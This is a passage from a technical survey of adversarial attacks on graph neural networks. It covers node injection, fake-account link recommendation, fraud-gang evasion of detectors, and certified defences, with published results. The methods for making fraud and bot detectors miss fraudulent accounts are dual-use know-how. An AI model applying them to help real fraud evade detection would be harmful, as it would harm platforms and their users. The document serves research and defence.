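An attacker who cannot change existing links can still register new accounts or publish new pages and link them to the targets. In this attack, called node injection, the attacker chooses how many nodes to create, what features they have and where their links go. These links run from the attacker's nodes to the targets, so the attacker can add in-links to a target but not out-links from it. Most studies of node injection nevertheless treat the graph as undirected.

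### What an injected node can reach

Let A be the adjacency matrix of the existing graph. After an injection, the matrix has extra rows and columns for the new nodes:

| | To existing nodes | To new nodes |
|---|---|---|
| From existing nodes | A | 0 |
| From new nodes | B | C |

The attacker chooses B and C. The block of zeros is for links from existing nodes to new ones, which only the owners of the existing nodes can create. Treating the graph as undirected fills this block with Bᵀ, which adds a link back from every existing node that a new node links to.

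If existing nodes have no links to new ones, no path along out-links leads from an existing node to a new one. Injected nodes therefore cannot change a trained model's predictions for existing nodes if the model averages only over out-links, however many layers it has.

Against models that use in-links, the attacker also benefits from controlling the new nodes' features. In the earlier example of a target with five neighbours at +1, the attacker had to add six neighbours at −1 or two at −3. One new node is enough if the attacker can give it features that score below −5. The damage an injected node does therefore depends heavily on which features the attacker is allowed to give it.

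### From hundreds of fake nodes to one

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, an early method that poisons the graph before the classifier trains on it. NIPA repeatedly picks a fake node, picks another node to link it to, and assigns the fake node a class label. A scoring function guides each choice and is trained by rewarding choices that lower the accuracy of a simulated classifier. Making the choices one at a time keeps the search manageable. With 281 fake nodes in Cora-ML, it leaves about 3,400 options to score, compared with about six million combinations of fake node, partner and label.

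The number of fake nodes was a percentage of the number of real nodes, and fake nodes had as many links on average as real ones. NIPA gave each fake node the graph's average node features plus random noise, rather than optimising the features. The table compares a GCN's accuracy after training on a graph poisoned by NIPA with its accuracy after an attack that chose links and labels at random.

| New nodes | Cora-ML, NIPA | Cora-ML, random | Citeseer, NIPA | Citeseer, random |
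|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| 1% | 79.0 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
| 5% | 74.6 | 82.0 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| 10% | 69.8 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

At 10% on Cora-ML, random choices alone account for almost 10 of the 16 points lost. NIPA's advantage is clearest with few nodes.

NIPA assumes that the defender will train on labels the attacker supplied. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, consider this unrealistic and point out that a sudden crowd of new followers is easy to notice. They instead allow the attacker only one new node with one link, added after training.

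Their first method, OPTI, optimises the new node's features and link from scratch for each target. Under this attack, a GCN misclassified every target in a graph of Reddit posts, 98.6% in a graph of Amazon products and 95.0% in Citeseer, including targets it already misclassified before the attack. Their second method, G-NIA, trains a neural network to generate the features and link for targets it has not seen. The network takes the target's representation, its correct class and the most likely wrong class, and produces features for the new node. A second part of the network uses those features to select a link to either the target or one of its neighbours. G-NIA is about 500 times faster than OPTI per attack and was nearly as effective.

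The results were much weaker on Citeseer when the attacker had only a substitute GCN. G-NIA's nodes made APPNP misclassify 28.9% of targets, up from 19.9% with no attack. On Reddit, the same kind of transfer attack still reached a misclassification rate of 99.9%. The type of features probably explains much of this gap. Citeseer features record only whether a paper contains each word, and the attacker may use only a limited number of words. Reddit features are continuous, and the attacker only has to keep each one within the range found in the graph. A fake post can therefore take an extreme value on every feature at once, which a real post is unlikely to do.

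### Which budget matters most

Node injection has three budgets: the number of new nodes, the number of links per new node and the number of features per new node. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) varied all three with an attack called GA2C. The attack can query the model and has access to the graph and the features, but not to the model's weights or the training labels.

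GA2C uses reinforcement learning. One network generates the new node's features, a second adds its links one at a time, and a third estimates how much damage the attack will eventually do. After each link, the attack receives a reward equal to the rise in the model's loss on the target, with a bonus if the prediction flips. By default, each new node has the average number of links and features for its graph. The table shows a GCN's accuracy by the number of new nodes per target.

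| New nodes per target | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| 1 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 51.8 | 52.8 |

The number of new nodes had the largest effect, followed by the number of links per node. Accuracy fell below 50% on Citeseer with twice the usual number of links per node, and on Cora with two and a half times the usual number. Extra features helped the attack least, and stopped helping at about one and a half times the usual number.

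This ranking is partly built into the budgets, because each new node comes with its own allowance of links and features, so three nodes have three times as many as one. Graph structure also contributes. A new node can link to the target only once, so its other links can affect the target only through neighbours. In a GCN, those other links also dilute the node's direct influence by raising its degree. Adding a second new node provides a second direct link to the target.

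Features matter despite the low rank of the feature budget, because an attacker needs well-chosen features but not many of them. With three new nodes on Cora, random features and random links left accuracy at 80.2%. GA2C's features with random links lowered it to 75.8%, and random features with GA2C's links lowered it to 76.3%. Using both GA2C's features and its links lowered accuracy to 57.1%, a much larger drop than the two separate effects added together.

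### Getting the target to make the link

An undirected injection assumes that the target accepts every connection, but on a network where both sides must agree, the target may refuse a fake account. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) avoids this assumption by never linking to the target. The attacker creates a small group of fake accounts that link only to each other. The platform's link recommender then suggests these accounts to the target as people to connect with.

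The attack's two aims conflict because a recommender usually proposes accounts that resemble the user, while an account usually has to differ from the user to change their predicted class. LiSA therefore trains two substitute models, one that predicts links and one that classifies nodes, and minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first loss is low when the link predictor connects the target to the fake accounts, and the second is low when the classifier puts the target in its second most likely class. LiSA alternates between adjusting the fake accounts' features and rearranging the links among them, and keeps retraining both substitutes as the graph changes. When Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka removed the link predictor, no links to the targets formed. When they removed the classifier instead, links formed but did little harm.

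They attacked 1,000 targets in each of five graphs, with five fake accounts per target, and assumed that each target would connect to the three accounts the recommender ranked highest. For comparison, they injected one fake node per target directly and varied the chance that its link formed. The table gives percentages of targets when the classifier is a GCN.

| Graph | Wrong with no attack | LiSA: linked to a fake | LiSA: wrong | Direct, link always forms | Direct, 50% form | Direct, 10% form |
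|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.7 | 52.3 | 48.6 | 61.2 | 45.3 | 25.9 |
| PubMed | 21.6 | 82.3 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 49.1 | 29.7 |
| Facebook pages | 11.7 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 71.4 | 43.9 | 17.7 |
| Amazon photo products | 7.7 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 39.8 | 27.1 | 11.4 |
| Amazon computer products | 14.7 | 34.0 | 35.5 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 22.3 |

On most of the graphs, LiSA does about as well as a direct injection whose links form half the time. If targets that never linked to a fake account were misclassified at the normal rate, then on Cora and PubMed, LiSA caused about three quarters of the targets that did link to be misclassified.

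The comparison favours LiSA in two ways. LiSA uses five fake nodes and up to three links per target, while direct injection uses one fake node and one link per target. The comparison also assumes that users accept all of the top three recommendations but can refuse the direct attacker's links. Real users ignore many recommendations, so LiSA's success would also fall as their acceptance rate fell.

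LiSA matters for defences that use link direction because the target creates the link. On a network where users follow each other, the target would follow the fake account, creating an out-link from the target. The restricted directed graph attack (RDGA) excludes such links because adding them would normally require breaking into the target's account, but LiSA does not require this. Sun, Wang and colleagues had already described attackers who manipulate real Facebook members into linking to fake profiles, but their attack, NIPA, adds the links directly.

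### Dividing links among a gang's new accounts

GA2C allows every new node the same number of links. The MonTi attack instead divides a shared budget among the new nodes, so some can get more links than others. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) presented MonTi as a model of organised fraud. A gang adds new nodes to make a detector classify the gang's own fraudulent nodes, the targets, as honest.

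The budget depends on the gang. Let B be the number of targets plus their direct neighbours, and B̄ the average of B over all gangs. Let d_T be the targets' average degree and d̄ the average degree in the graph. Then

new nodes = ρ · min(B, B̄),

total links = new nodes × min(d_T, ξ · d̄),

where ρ and ξ are chosen fractions. The number of new nodes and the number of links per node are each rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one. For example, take a gang with B = 60, which is below the average, and ρ = 0.05. The gang gets three new nodes. If the second rule allows ten links per node, it has 30 links to divide.

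MonTi uses a transformer to process the targets, nearby nodes and new nodes together, and produces the features and links of all the new nodes in one pass. It scores each possible link by the similarity between the learned representations of its two ends. Every new node first gets its best-scoring link to a target, which uses three of the 30 links in the example. The other 27 go to the best-scoring pairs anywhere, so one new node might end up with 18 links and another with two.

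Choi, Kim and Whang tested MonTi on three graphs: news articles linked when the same users tweeted them (GossipCop-S), Yelp reviews (YelpChi) and medical insurance claims (LifeIns). They computed the attack on a GCN and transferred it to three specialised fraud detectors. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack.

| Detector | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
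|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

On GossipCop-S, G-NIA raised the same three rates only to 60.7%, 66.3% and 25.8%. But MonTi's results vary widely between graphs. The insurance detectors withstood most of the transferred attack, although MonTi made a GCN miss 99.5% of fraudulent claims when the GCN was also the model under attack.

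Letting MonTi give new nodes different numbers of links contributed little to the attack. Giving every new node the same number lowered the miss rates on GossipCop-S by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Replacing MonTi's links with random ones lowered them by 4 to 9 points, and replacing its features with those of random real nodes lowered them by 11 to 18 points. As with GA2C, the attack depends more on the new nodes' features and link targets than on how many links each node has.

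Larger gangs gained more from the attack. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with B of ten or less, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with B above 1,000. Part of this difference comes from the budget formula, which gives larger gangs more new nodes and the smallest gangs only one.

### What it costs to look normal

A new node with thousands of links or impossible features would be easy to find, so most attacks limit how unusual it may be. Limits on features can make an attack much less effective. The table gives misclassification rates with and without the feature limits.

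| Limit on the new nodes' features | Attack | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words, not the maximum | OPTI on a GCN, Citeseer | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Copied from random real nodes | MonTi on CARE-GNN, GossipCop-S | 88.8% | 78.2% |
| Copied from random real nodes | MonTi on GAGA, GossipCop-S | 43.7% | 25.7% |
| Copied from a real node in the likeliest wrong class | One node against three targets, GCN, Reddit | 92.6% | 6.4% |

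In the Reddit test, the unlimited attack was G-NIA. The model misclassified 3.9% of targets with no attack, so adding a single node with a real post's features had almost no effect. The limited version also chose its links at random, which accounts for some of the gap. Copying features weakened MonTi less against CARE-GNN, perhaps because about three quarters of the GossipCop-S articles are not fraudulent. Features copied from a random article there usually look honest, as the gang wants.

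A limit on features can also force the attacker to create more nodes. In the five-neighbour example, if the platform rejects any account scoring below −1, the attacker needs six accounts instead of one, and six are easier to spot as a group.

Limiting the degree of new nodes also weakens the attack. NIPA and GA2C both did more damage when their new nodes could have more links than average. Sun, Wang and colleagues kept to the average degree and then checked whether the poisoned graph still looked normal. With 10% new nodes in Cora-ML, the Gini coefficient, which here measures how unequal the nodes' degrees are, rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to 1,612. They consider the clean and poisoned graphs very similar. But statistics for a whole graph reveal little about whether any single new node looks suspicious, and these statistics don't cover node features.

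A stricter limit requires new nodes to resemble their neighbours. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked whether injection attacks have a weakness despite their success. One likely weakness is that features written to contradict a target also make the new node unlike it, so a filter such as GNNGuard can cut the link. Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka used a link-prediction model to measure the similarity between directly injected nodes and their targets on a scale from −1 to 1, and the values were most often around −0.4. LiSA's fake accounts were highly similar to their targets and still did harm. A node that one model rates as similar to its target can therefore still harm another model, though a filter that uses the classifier's own representations might catch it.

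Link direction can also help identify injected nodes. Fake accounts can follow real ones and each other, but few or no real accounts will follow them. Undirected degree hides this, because an account with four out-links and no in-links has the same degree as one with two of each. Link direction is weak evidence on its own, since genuine new accounts and newly published papers also start with no in-links.

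### What BBRW does to injected links

Hou and colleagues tested BBRW, which gives in-links less weight than out-links, against G-NIA. They kept the direction of the injected links and report that adding BBRW to the models greatly reduced the damage. They present the result in a chart, with no table of accuracies.

The arithmetic predicts the direction of the effect. Suppose the five-neighbour target has three out-links and two in-links, and β = 0.8. The genuine neighbours provide 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.8 units of support, and one injected in-link has weight 0.2. The new node must therefore score below −14 to flip the prediction, compared with −5 when both directions count equally. Features that record only which words a paper contains may not allow such a score. Continuous features might, so BBRW also needs a limit on extreme features, which a robust average such as the soft median would provide.

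Node injection also removes the main reason to keep β below 1, because an attacker who can only create nodes cannot edit the reference lists of papers that the target cites. The new node's weight in the target's representation is proportional to β(1 − β) if it links to a cited paper and to 1 − β if it links directly to the target, so both weights are zero at β = 1.

A defender who is sure that nobody can hijack existing accounts might therefore prefer a model that uses only out-links, even if it is a few points less accurate than BBRW when there is no attack. However, such a model is immune only to evasion attacks. If the training data includes fake nodes with false labels, as in NIPA, those nodes can change the model's weights whichever way their links point.

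LiSA reverses the advantage because BBRW gives a link a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2 when the target follows a fake account. A score below −3.5 is then enough to flip the prediction, which is easier for the attacker to reach than the −5 needed when both directions count equally. Hou and colleagues tested only G-NIA, so nobody has measured how much accuracy BBRW would lose to an attack in which users link to the fake accounts. A platform could reduce this risk by giving less weight to links that its own recommender prompted, since it has a record of them.

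## Guarantees for a fixed link budget

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. A failed attack does not prove this. Attacks give an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit, which is the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

### Fixed and fragile links

Bojchevski and Günnemann developed the first certificates for link changes in graph neural networks. Their method covers models that, like APPNP, spread scores over the graph by personalised PageRank. The main one is π-PPNP. To classify a node, π-PPNP in effect sends a random walker out from it. At every step the walker follows a random out-link with probability α or stops with probability 1 − α. The node's final score for each class is the average score of the nodes where such walks stop. (In APPNP, α has the opposite meaning,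 the probability of jumping back.)

The defender decides which links an attacker could change. Fixed links are always present, while the attacker can add or remove fragile links. Any other possible link stays absent. The attacker has a global budget B for the total number of changes and a local budget b_v for changes to the links leaving node v. The certificate depends on the worst-case margin, which is the target's lowest margin over all the graphs these rules allow. If this margin is positive, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

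The method treats each direction of a link as a separate link, so it can model the restricted directed graph attack (RDGA). To do this, the defender excludes the target's possible new out-links from the fragile set and marks its existing out-links as fixed. For an attacker who controls only a few accounts, the fragile set would contain the links leaving those accounts.

### A three-node example

Suppose node t links to node a, while a and an unrelated node b each link only to themselves. A node's score here is its score for the right class minus its score for a wrong one, which is +1 for t and a and −1 for b. With α = 0.85, a walk from t stops at t 15% of the time and at a 85% of the time, so the margin of t is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.

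The attacker may add t→b, a→b or both. If the attacker adds only t→b, the walker's first step leads to a or b with equal probability, and the margin is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15. If the attacker adds only a→b, the margin of a itself, m_a, satisfies

m_a = 0.15 + 0.85 × (m_a − 1)/2,

which gives m_a = −0.48. The margin of t is then 0.15 + 0.85 × (−0.48) = −0.26. The table also shows the margins for α = 0.5.

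| Links added | Margin of t, α = 0.85 | Margin of t, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| t→b | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| a→b | −0.26 | 0.67 |
| Both | −0.48 | 0.33 |

At α = 0.85, the attacker can flip the prediction without touching the target's out-links, so protecting those links does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. Adding a→b does more damage than adding t→b because the walker passes through t only once but keeps returning to a, and can move to b on each visit.

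At α = 0.5 the walks are shorter and the direct link does more damage, but adding either link or both does not flip the prediction. In this graph, t has a certificate against both links whenever α is below 2/3. At every α, t also has a certificate against any number of new links from b to t, because a walker that starts at t never uses them.

### Why local budgets have an exact solution

With 10,000 fragile links there are 2^10,000 possible graphs. But if the attacker has only local budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann can find the worst graph exactly. They treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the attacker chooses which out-links the walker will find at each node. Because each node has its own budget, a change at one node leaves the other nodes' budgets untouched.

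The algorithm, policy iteration, starts with any set of changes and repeatedly improves it. Let r_i be node i's score for the wrong class minus its score for the right class. In each round, the algorithm first solves

x_i = r_i + α × (the average of x_j over the current out-links of i).

The value x_i is the total score that a walker starting at i can expect to collect for the wrong class before stopping. It equals minus the margin of i, divided by 1 − α. For every fragile link from i to j, the algorithm then computes

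ℓ_ij = (1 − 2A_ij) (x_j − (x_i − r_i)/α).

Here A is the original adjacency matrix, and the first bracket is +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion, as in the flip formula. The fraction (x_i − r_i)/α is the average of x over the current out-links of i. Adding a link helps the attacker if it leads to a node whose x is above this average, and deleting one helps if it leads to a node whose x is below it. At each node i, the algorithm selects the b_i changes with the largest positive values of ℓ, or all the positive ones if there are fewer than b_i. It applies the selected changes to the original graph and repeats until the selection stays the same.

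In the example at α = 0.85, x is −6.67 for t and a and +6.67 for b. Both t→b and a→b have ℓ = 13.3, so the algorithm adds both in the first round. In the second round, ℓ is still positive for both links, at 1.7, and the algorithm stops.

No round weakens the attack. The differences between x_j and the average add up to zero over a node's current out-links, so any selection of links for which they add up to more than zero has a higher average. Raising x at one node never lowers it at another, since x enters every average with a positive weight. The final graph is therefore the worst one for every target at once. Checking all the nodes in Cora-ML, which has seven classes, takes 42 runs, one for each ordered pair of classes. Even with 10,000 fragile links, a run took a few rounds and finished in seconds.

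This saving disappears under RDGA because the protected links depend on the target, so the defender would need a separate set of runs for each target.

### Why a global budget makes the problem hard

Under a global budget, each change at one node leaves fewer changes for the others. With B = 1 in the example, the attacker must choose between t→b and a→b. Both have the same ℓ, but only a→b flips the prediction. The formula for ℓ does not include how often a walk from t reaches each node, which depends on the target and on the attacker's other changes.

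Bojchevski and Günnemann show that this problem is at least as hard as link building, the problem of choosing the k new in-links that raise a web page's PageRank the most. The k links come from k different pages, so a local budget of one per page would allow all of them. *An approximation algorithm for the link building problem* (2012) notes that a new in-link can only raise a page's PageRank, while a new out-link can lower it. Without a total limit, the best choice would therefore be to add every in-link. With a limit of k, the choice is hard because the links interact. If page u gains a link to the target, it passes less PageRank through its other links, and one of those may lead to another chosen page.

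Link building is NP-hard, so no fast exact method exists for all graphs unless P = NP. It is also W[1]-hard in k, so keeping k small probably doesn't make it tractable on large graphs. *An approximation algorithm for the link building problem* gives a fast method that gets within a constant factor of the best PageRank. That isn't enough for a certificate, which depends on whether the difference between two scores changes sign.

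Other rules that tie links together can also make the problem hard. *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (2009) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete if certain pairs of fragile links cannot both be present.

The hard part of link building is choosing the pages. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail, 2018) proves that if the attacker already has a set of pages and controls only their out-links, the best attack is for each page to link to the target and to nothing else. The paper's formulas for an isolated group show that, at α = 0.85, ten such pages multiply the target's PageRank by 9.5. If the ten pages also all link to each other, the factor is only 4.6. In an attack on a classifier, the attacker would promote a page like b, which scores badly, and the useful links would come from pages that walks from t often visit.

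For attacks with a global budget, Bojchevski and Günnemann settle for a lower bound on the worst-case margin. They write the attack as a linear program in which each fragile link is either on or off, then replace the exact count of changes with a discounted one. A change at node i costs

x_i / x̄_i

instead of 1. In this formula, x_i measures how often the walk visits i, and x̄_i is an upper limit on that number, which policy iteration can supply. The cost is never more than 1, so the attacker in the linear program can do everything a real attacker could and possibly more. If even this attacker fails, the prediction is safe. If this attacker succeeds, the question stays open unless the suggested changes also work on the real model.

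### Results on citation graphs

In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann set the local budget to

b_v = max(d_v − 11 + s, 0),

where d_v is the number of links leaving v and s is the attack strength. The weaker settings protect most of the graph. At s = 6, only nodes with at least six links can change at all, and the average paper in their version of Cora-ML has 3.6. At s = 10, a node can change all but one of its links' worth of budget, which adds up to about 7,300 changes across Cora-ML. A minimum set of links that kept the graph connected was always fixed.

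Far more nodes had certificates when the attacker could only remove links than when the attacker could also add them. This agrees with the evidence from attacks, but the certificates don't depend on how well anyone searched for an attack. With only local budgets, the method is exact, so every node without a certificate has a known set of changes that flips its prediction.

Adding a global budget protected many more nodes, as expected when the local budgets allow thousands of changes. That test used 150 random papers and allowed only deletions.

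Lowering α substantially increased the number of certified nodes and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Nodes were also safer when more of the papers within two links shared their class, because an attacker then has to redirect more of the walks to make the model predict the wrong class.

Certificates can also guide training. Bojchevski and Günnemann added a penalty for every training node with a worst-case margin below a chosen value. Training against attacks of strength s = 10 raised the share of nodes certified at that strength by around 13%. With this penalty, the F1 score on Citeseer, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 to 0.73. However, the attacks used in training could only delete links, so the gain does not show that the model resists forged links.

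The theory treats links as directed, but the experiments probably used symmetrised graphs, which store each citation in both directions. PubMed has 44,324 links before preparation and exactly twice as many afterwards, with the same 19,717 papers. Citeseer's link count rises from 4,715 to 7,336, even though preparation removes more than a third of its papers. Cora-ML also gains links while losing papers. Removing papers cannot create links, so symmetrisation is the most likely explanation.

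The attacker in these tests could still change one direction at a time. But a walk could go from a paper to the papers that cite it as well as those it cites, so attackers could exploit both directions. The published shares of certified nodes therefore don't show how safe a model would be if it used only genuine out-links.

### Exact checks for other networks

The PageRank method does not cover networks with nonlinear functions between rounds of message passing. For these networks, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) show in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete, even for one fixed network. Their program, Roblight, still gives exact answers on small citation graphs.

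Roblight marks all fragile links as undecided and computes the highest and lowest values each node's representation could take. If these limits rule out a change of class, it stops. Otherwise it picks an undecided link, usually one close to the target, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the link and one without it. It repeats this until it finds a successful attack or has ruled out every case.

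The table shows how many deletions it takes to change a prediction in a network with four layers. The sum and mean versions differ in how each node pools its neighbours. "Unsolved" means Roblight ran out of time after ten minutes.

| Graph and pooling | One deletion | Two or more | No number is enough | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 21.4% | 24.5% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| Cora, mean | 19.8% | 27.7% | 52.5% | 0.1% |
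| Citeseer, sum | 15.7% | 11.4% | 72.1% | 0.8% |
| Citeseer, mean | 17.1% | 9.3% | 73.0% | 0.5% |

More than half of the predictions stay the same whichever links are deleted. Some do so only because the paper being classified has few or no links to delete, which probably explains the higher share on Citeseer. Unchanged predictions may also be wrong, since Lu and colleagues test only whether predictions change.

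The links in these graphs keep their direction. The network collects information through each node's in-links, and the local budget limits changes to those in-links. A daily limit on how many accounts each user can follow would not be a local budget here, because it limits out-links.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) tests additions and deletions separately. The addition tests allow only one randomly chosen missing link into each node to be added. A real attacker could choose among thousands, so a prediction that passes this test may still be easy to change. In the deletion tests on Cora and Citeseer, networks that use mean aggregation were much less robust than those that use sum or maximum aggregation. Lu and colleagues found little difference between sum and mean, so the weakness may depend on the network's depth or training.

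### Certificates against poisoning

All these certificates cover only evasion attacks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers poisoning with a defense that divides the links of an undirected graph into groups. A fixed rule assigns each link to a group based on the features of the two linked nodes. The defender trains a separate network on each group, and the networks vote on every prediction.

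An added or deleted link affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two votes. If 500 networks vote for the right class and 200 for the runner-up, adding or deleting up to 149 links cannot change the result. Rewiring a link counts as two changes.

But citation graphs have too few links to divide among many networks. With 800 groups, each network trained on Cora-ML would get about ten links. Gosch and colleagues found that the combined networks did worse than an MLP. They therefore trained a first network on each group, used it to add artificial links between papers that it confidently put in the same class, and trained a second network on the denser graph. This restored accuracy without an attack to about 76% and gave certificates that beat the MLP. They report that an earlier certificate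 of this kind did not beat it.

The method has no separate budgets for additions and deletions or for the two directions of a link. However, the defender can put links known to be clean into every group. If an attacker could not change the out-links of most papers, including those links in every group might largely solve the shortage of links, but Gosch and colleagues did not test this.

### Randomised smoothing

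Randomised smoothing can certify almost any model because it uses only the model's predictions. The defender makes many random copies of the graph, adding each missing link with probability p₊ and deleting each existing link with probability p₋. The model classifies the target node in every copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction. If that class receives a large enough share of the votes, no small change to the original graph can overturn the prediction.

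Akhondzadeh and colleagues used p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.4 for one certificate on Cora-ML. With these rates, each link in the original graph is missing from 40% of the copies. If an attacker deletes a link from the original graph, it is missing from 99.9% of them. In the worst case, the model is right in every copy that has the link and in half of those without it. The right class then gets 60% + 20% = 80% of the votes before the attack and about half afterwards, so it needs about 80% of the votes before the attack to be safe from one deletion. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

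| Change to the original graph | Vote share needed |
|---|---|
| One deletion | 80.0% |
| Two deletions | 92.0% |
| Three deletions | 96.8% |
| One addition | 99.92% |

Additions are much harder to certify because only one copy in a thousand contains any particular missing link. The model could be wrong in all of those copies with almost no effect on its vote share, but after the attacker adds the link, 60% of the copies contain it. The defender also has to estimate the vote share from a limited number of copies. Certifying one addition with 99% confidence would require the model to be right in every one of about 5,500 copies.

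Raising p₊ would make additions easier to certify, but the extra random links would obscure the real graph. In a directed graph the size of Cora-ML, p₊ = 0.001 already adds about 9,000 random links to each copy, which keeps only about 5,000 real ones. These certificates are therefore weakest against added links, the change that attackers use most.

Treating links into and out of a target separately could help. A defender who is certain that nobody can change a target's out-links could leave them unchanged in every copy and randomise only the other links. The copies would then keep more reliable evidence about the target. No certificate published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this, or to set separate budgets for the two directions.

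### Certified results for BBRW

Policy iteration does not apply directly to biased bidirectional random walk (BBRW) message passing. In BBRW, each link enters the averages at both of its endpoints, so the attacker can no longer choose each node's out-links separately.

Hou and colleagues used randomised smoothing instead. They report that BBRW-GCN has much better certified robustness than a GCN over a range of budgets. They show this only in a chart and do not list the certified accuracies or noise rates in the text, so the result is hard to compare with other certificates.

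The improvement is also not clear evidence for trusting out-links. Random noise gives a target about as many out-links as in-links, so their different weights in BBRW roughly cancel out on average. BBRW also divides each node's sum differently from a GCN, which may explain some of the gain. Comparing β = 0.8 with β = 0.5 in the same model would separate the two explanations.

The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy graphs. The attack experiments run a single BBRW-GCN on the original graph, so the guarantee does not cover the model they test.

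### Attacks on the certificates themselves

An attacker can also try to reduce the number of nodes the defender can certify. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran their evolutionary attack, EvA, with the share of certified nodes as the score to reduce. Testing each set of link changes on a new batch of noisy graphs would have been very slow, so they reused the same batch and redrew the noise only for the changed links.

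The certificates covered up to three deletions and no additions. After EvA attacked Cora-ML with a 5% budget, certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy of an MLP. The smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same, so testing the model on labelled papers would not have revealed the attack.

Certified accuracy can fall even when ordinary accuracy does not, because a certificate requires far more votes than a correct prediction does. If the right class drops from 97% of the votes to 96%, the prediction is still correct, but the share is now below the 96.8% needed to certify it against three deletions.

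The attack does not disprove any certificate, because EvA changed the graph before the defender computed the certificates and made far more changes than they cover. A defender could compute them on a copy of the graph that predates the attack, but those guarantees would hold only while the current graph stayed within three deletions of that copy. On a social network that gains links every minute, a certificate that allows no additions would stop applying almost immediately.

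## Attacks on payment and social networks

A fixed link budget counts every change as equally difficult, but on real networks some links are much harder to create than others. A new account can easily follow a celebrity but may be unable to get the celebrity to follow back. Studies of fraud, money laundering and social bots include these differences in their threat models. In most of these studies the attacker also owns the target, which affects the link direction a defender should trust.

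### A price for each link

*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) assigns a separate effort value to every possible link change. The attacker owns fraudulent accounts and wants a detector to classify them as normal with the least total effort. In a friendship network, linking two of the attacker's own accounts takes little effort. Linking one to a normal user takes more because the attacker must first compromise that user's account. A separate limit caps the number of changes per node.

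If C_ij is the price of changing the link from i to j, an attack with flip matrix P costs

Σ C_ij P_ij.

When every price is 1, this is the ordinary budget ‖P‖₀. The restricted directed graph attack (RDGA) is equivalent to setting an infinite price for the target's out-links and a price of 1 for all other links. Intermediate prices are more realistic. Suppose a link between the attacker's own accounts costs 1 and a link to a compromised user costs 10. An attack that needs links to three compromised users then costs at least 30, so it exceeds a budget of 20 however many fake accounts the attacker has.

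Wang and Gong designed their attack for a detector that spreads reputation scores along links and uses no neural network. In many tests, the share of the attacker's accounts that the detector missed rose from 0 to above 90%. Knowing 20% of the graph was enough for an effective attack. The same changes also misled a GCN, though less than Nettack's did. Three of the four test graphs were real networks with artificial fraudsters, and the fourth was a Twitter graph with real ones. The method treats links as undirected, so the results don't show which link direction caused the errors.

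Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, cite research that found Twitter followers on sale for $20 to $100 per thousand, or 2 to 10 cents per in-link. This supports RDGA's assumption that in-links are cheap to forge.

The same research found that sellers often used hijacked accounts, so break-ins aren't always expensive either. But sellers can use any available accounts, while an attacker who wants to change the out-links of a particular target, or of the accounts it follows, needs those specific accounts, which probably cost much more.

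### Fraudulent accounts on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of payments. A transaction needs the sender's cryptographic signature but not the receiver's consent, and nobody can delete it afterwards. The owner of a fraudulent account can therefore add out-links to any address, but can add in-links only from other accounts they control. Each link costs a transaction fee plus the amount sent.

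Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy of the University of Luxembourg tested attacks that have to use valid transactions in *The Feature-Space Illusion* (2026). Their dataset, ETHFRAUD-30K, contains 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. The attacker can't set an account's features directly because the detector computes them from the account's transactions. A new transaction therefore adds a neighbour and changes the account's features.

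The attack needed only two or three transactions to succeed 78.4% of the time against GATv2, a graph attention network. The cost of these transactions was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. Against GraphSAGE, the attack failed 85.2% of the time. GraphSAGE also detected fraud well when not under attack, with an F1 score of 0.905.

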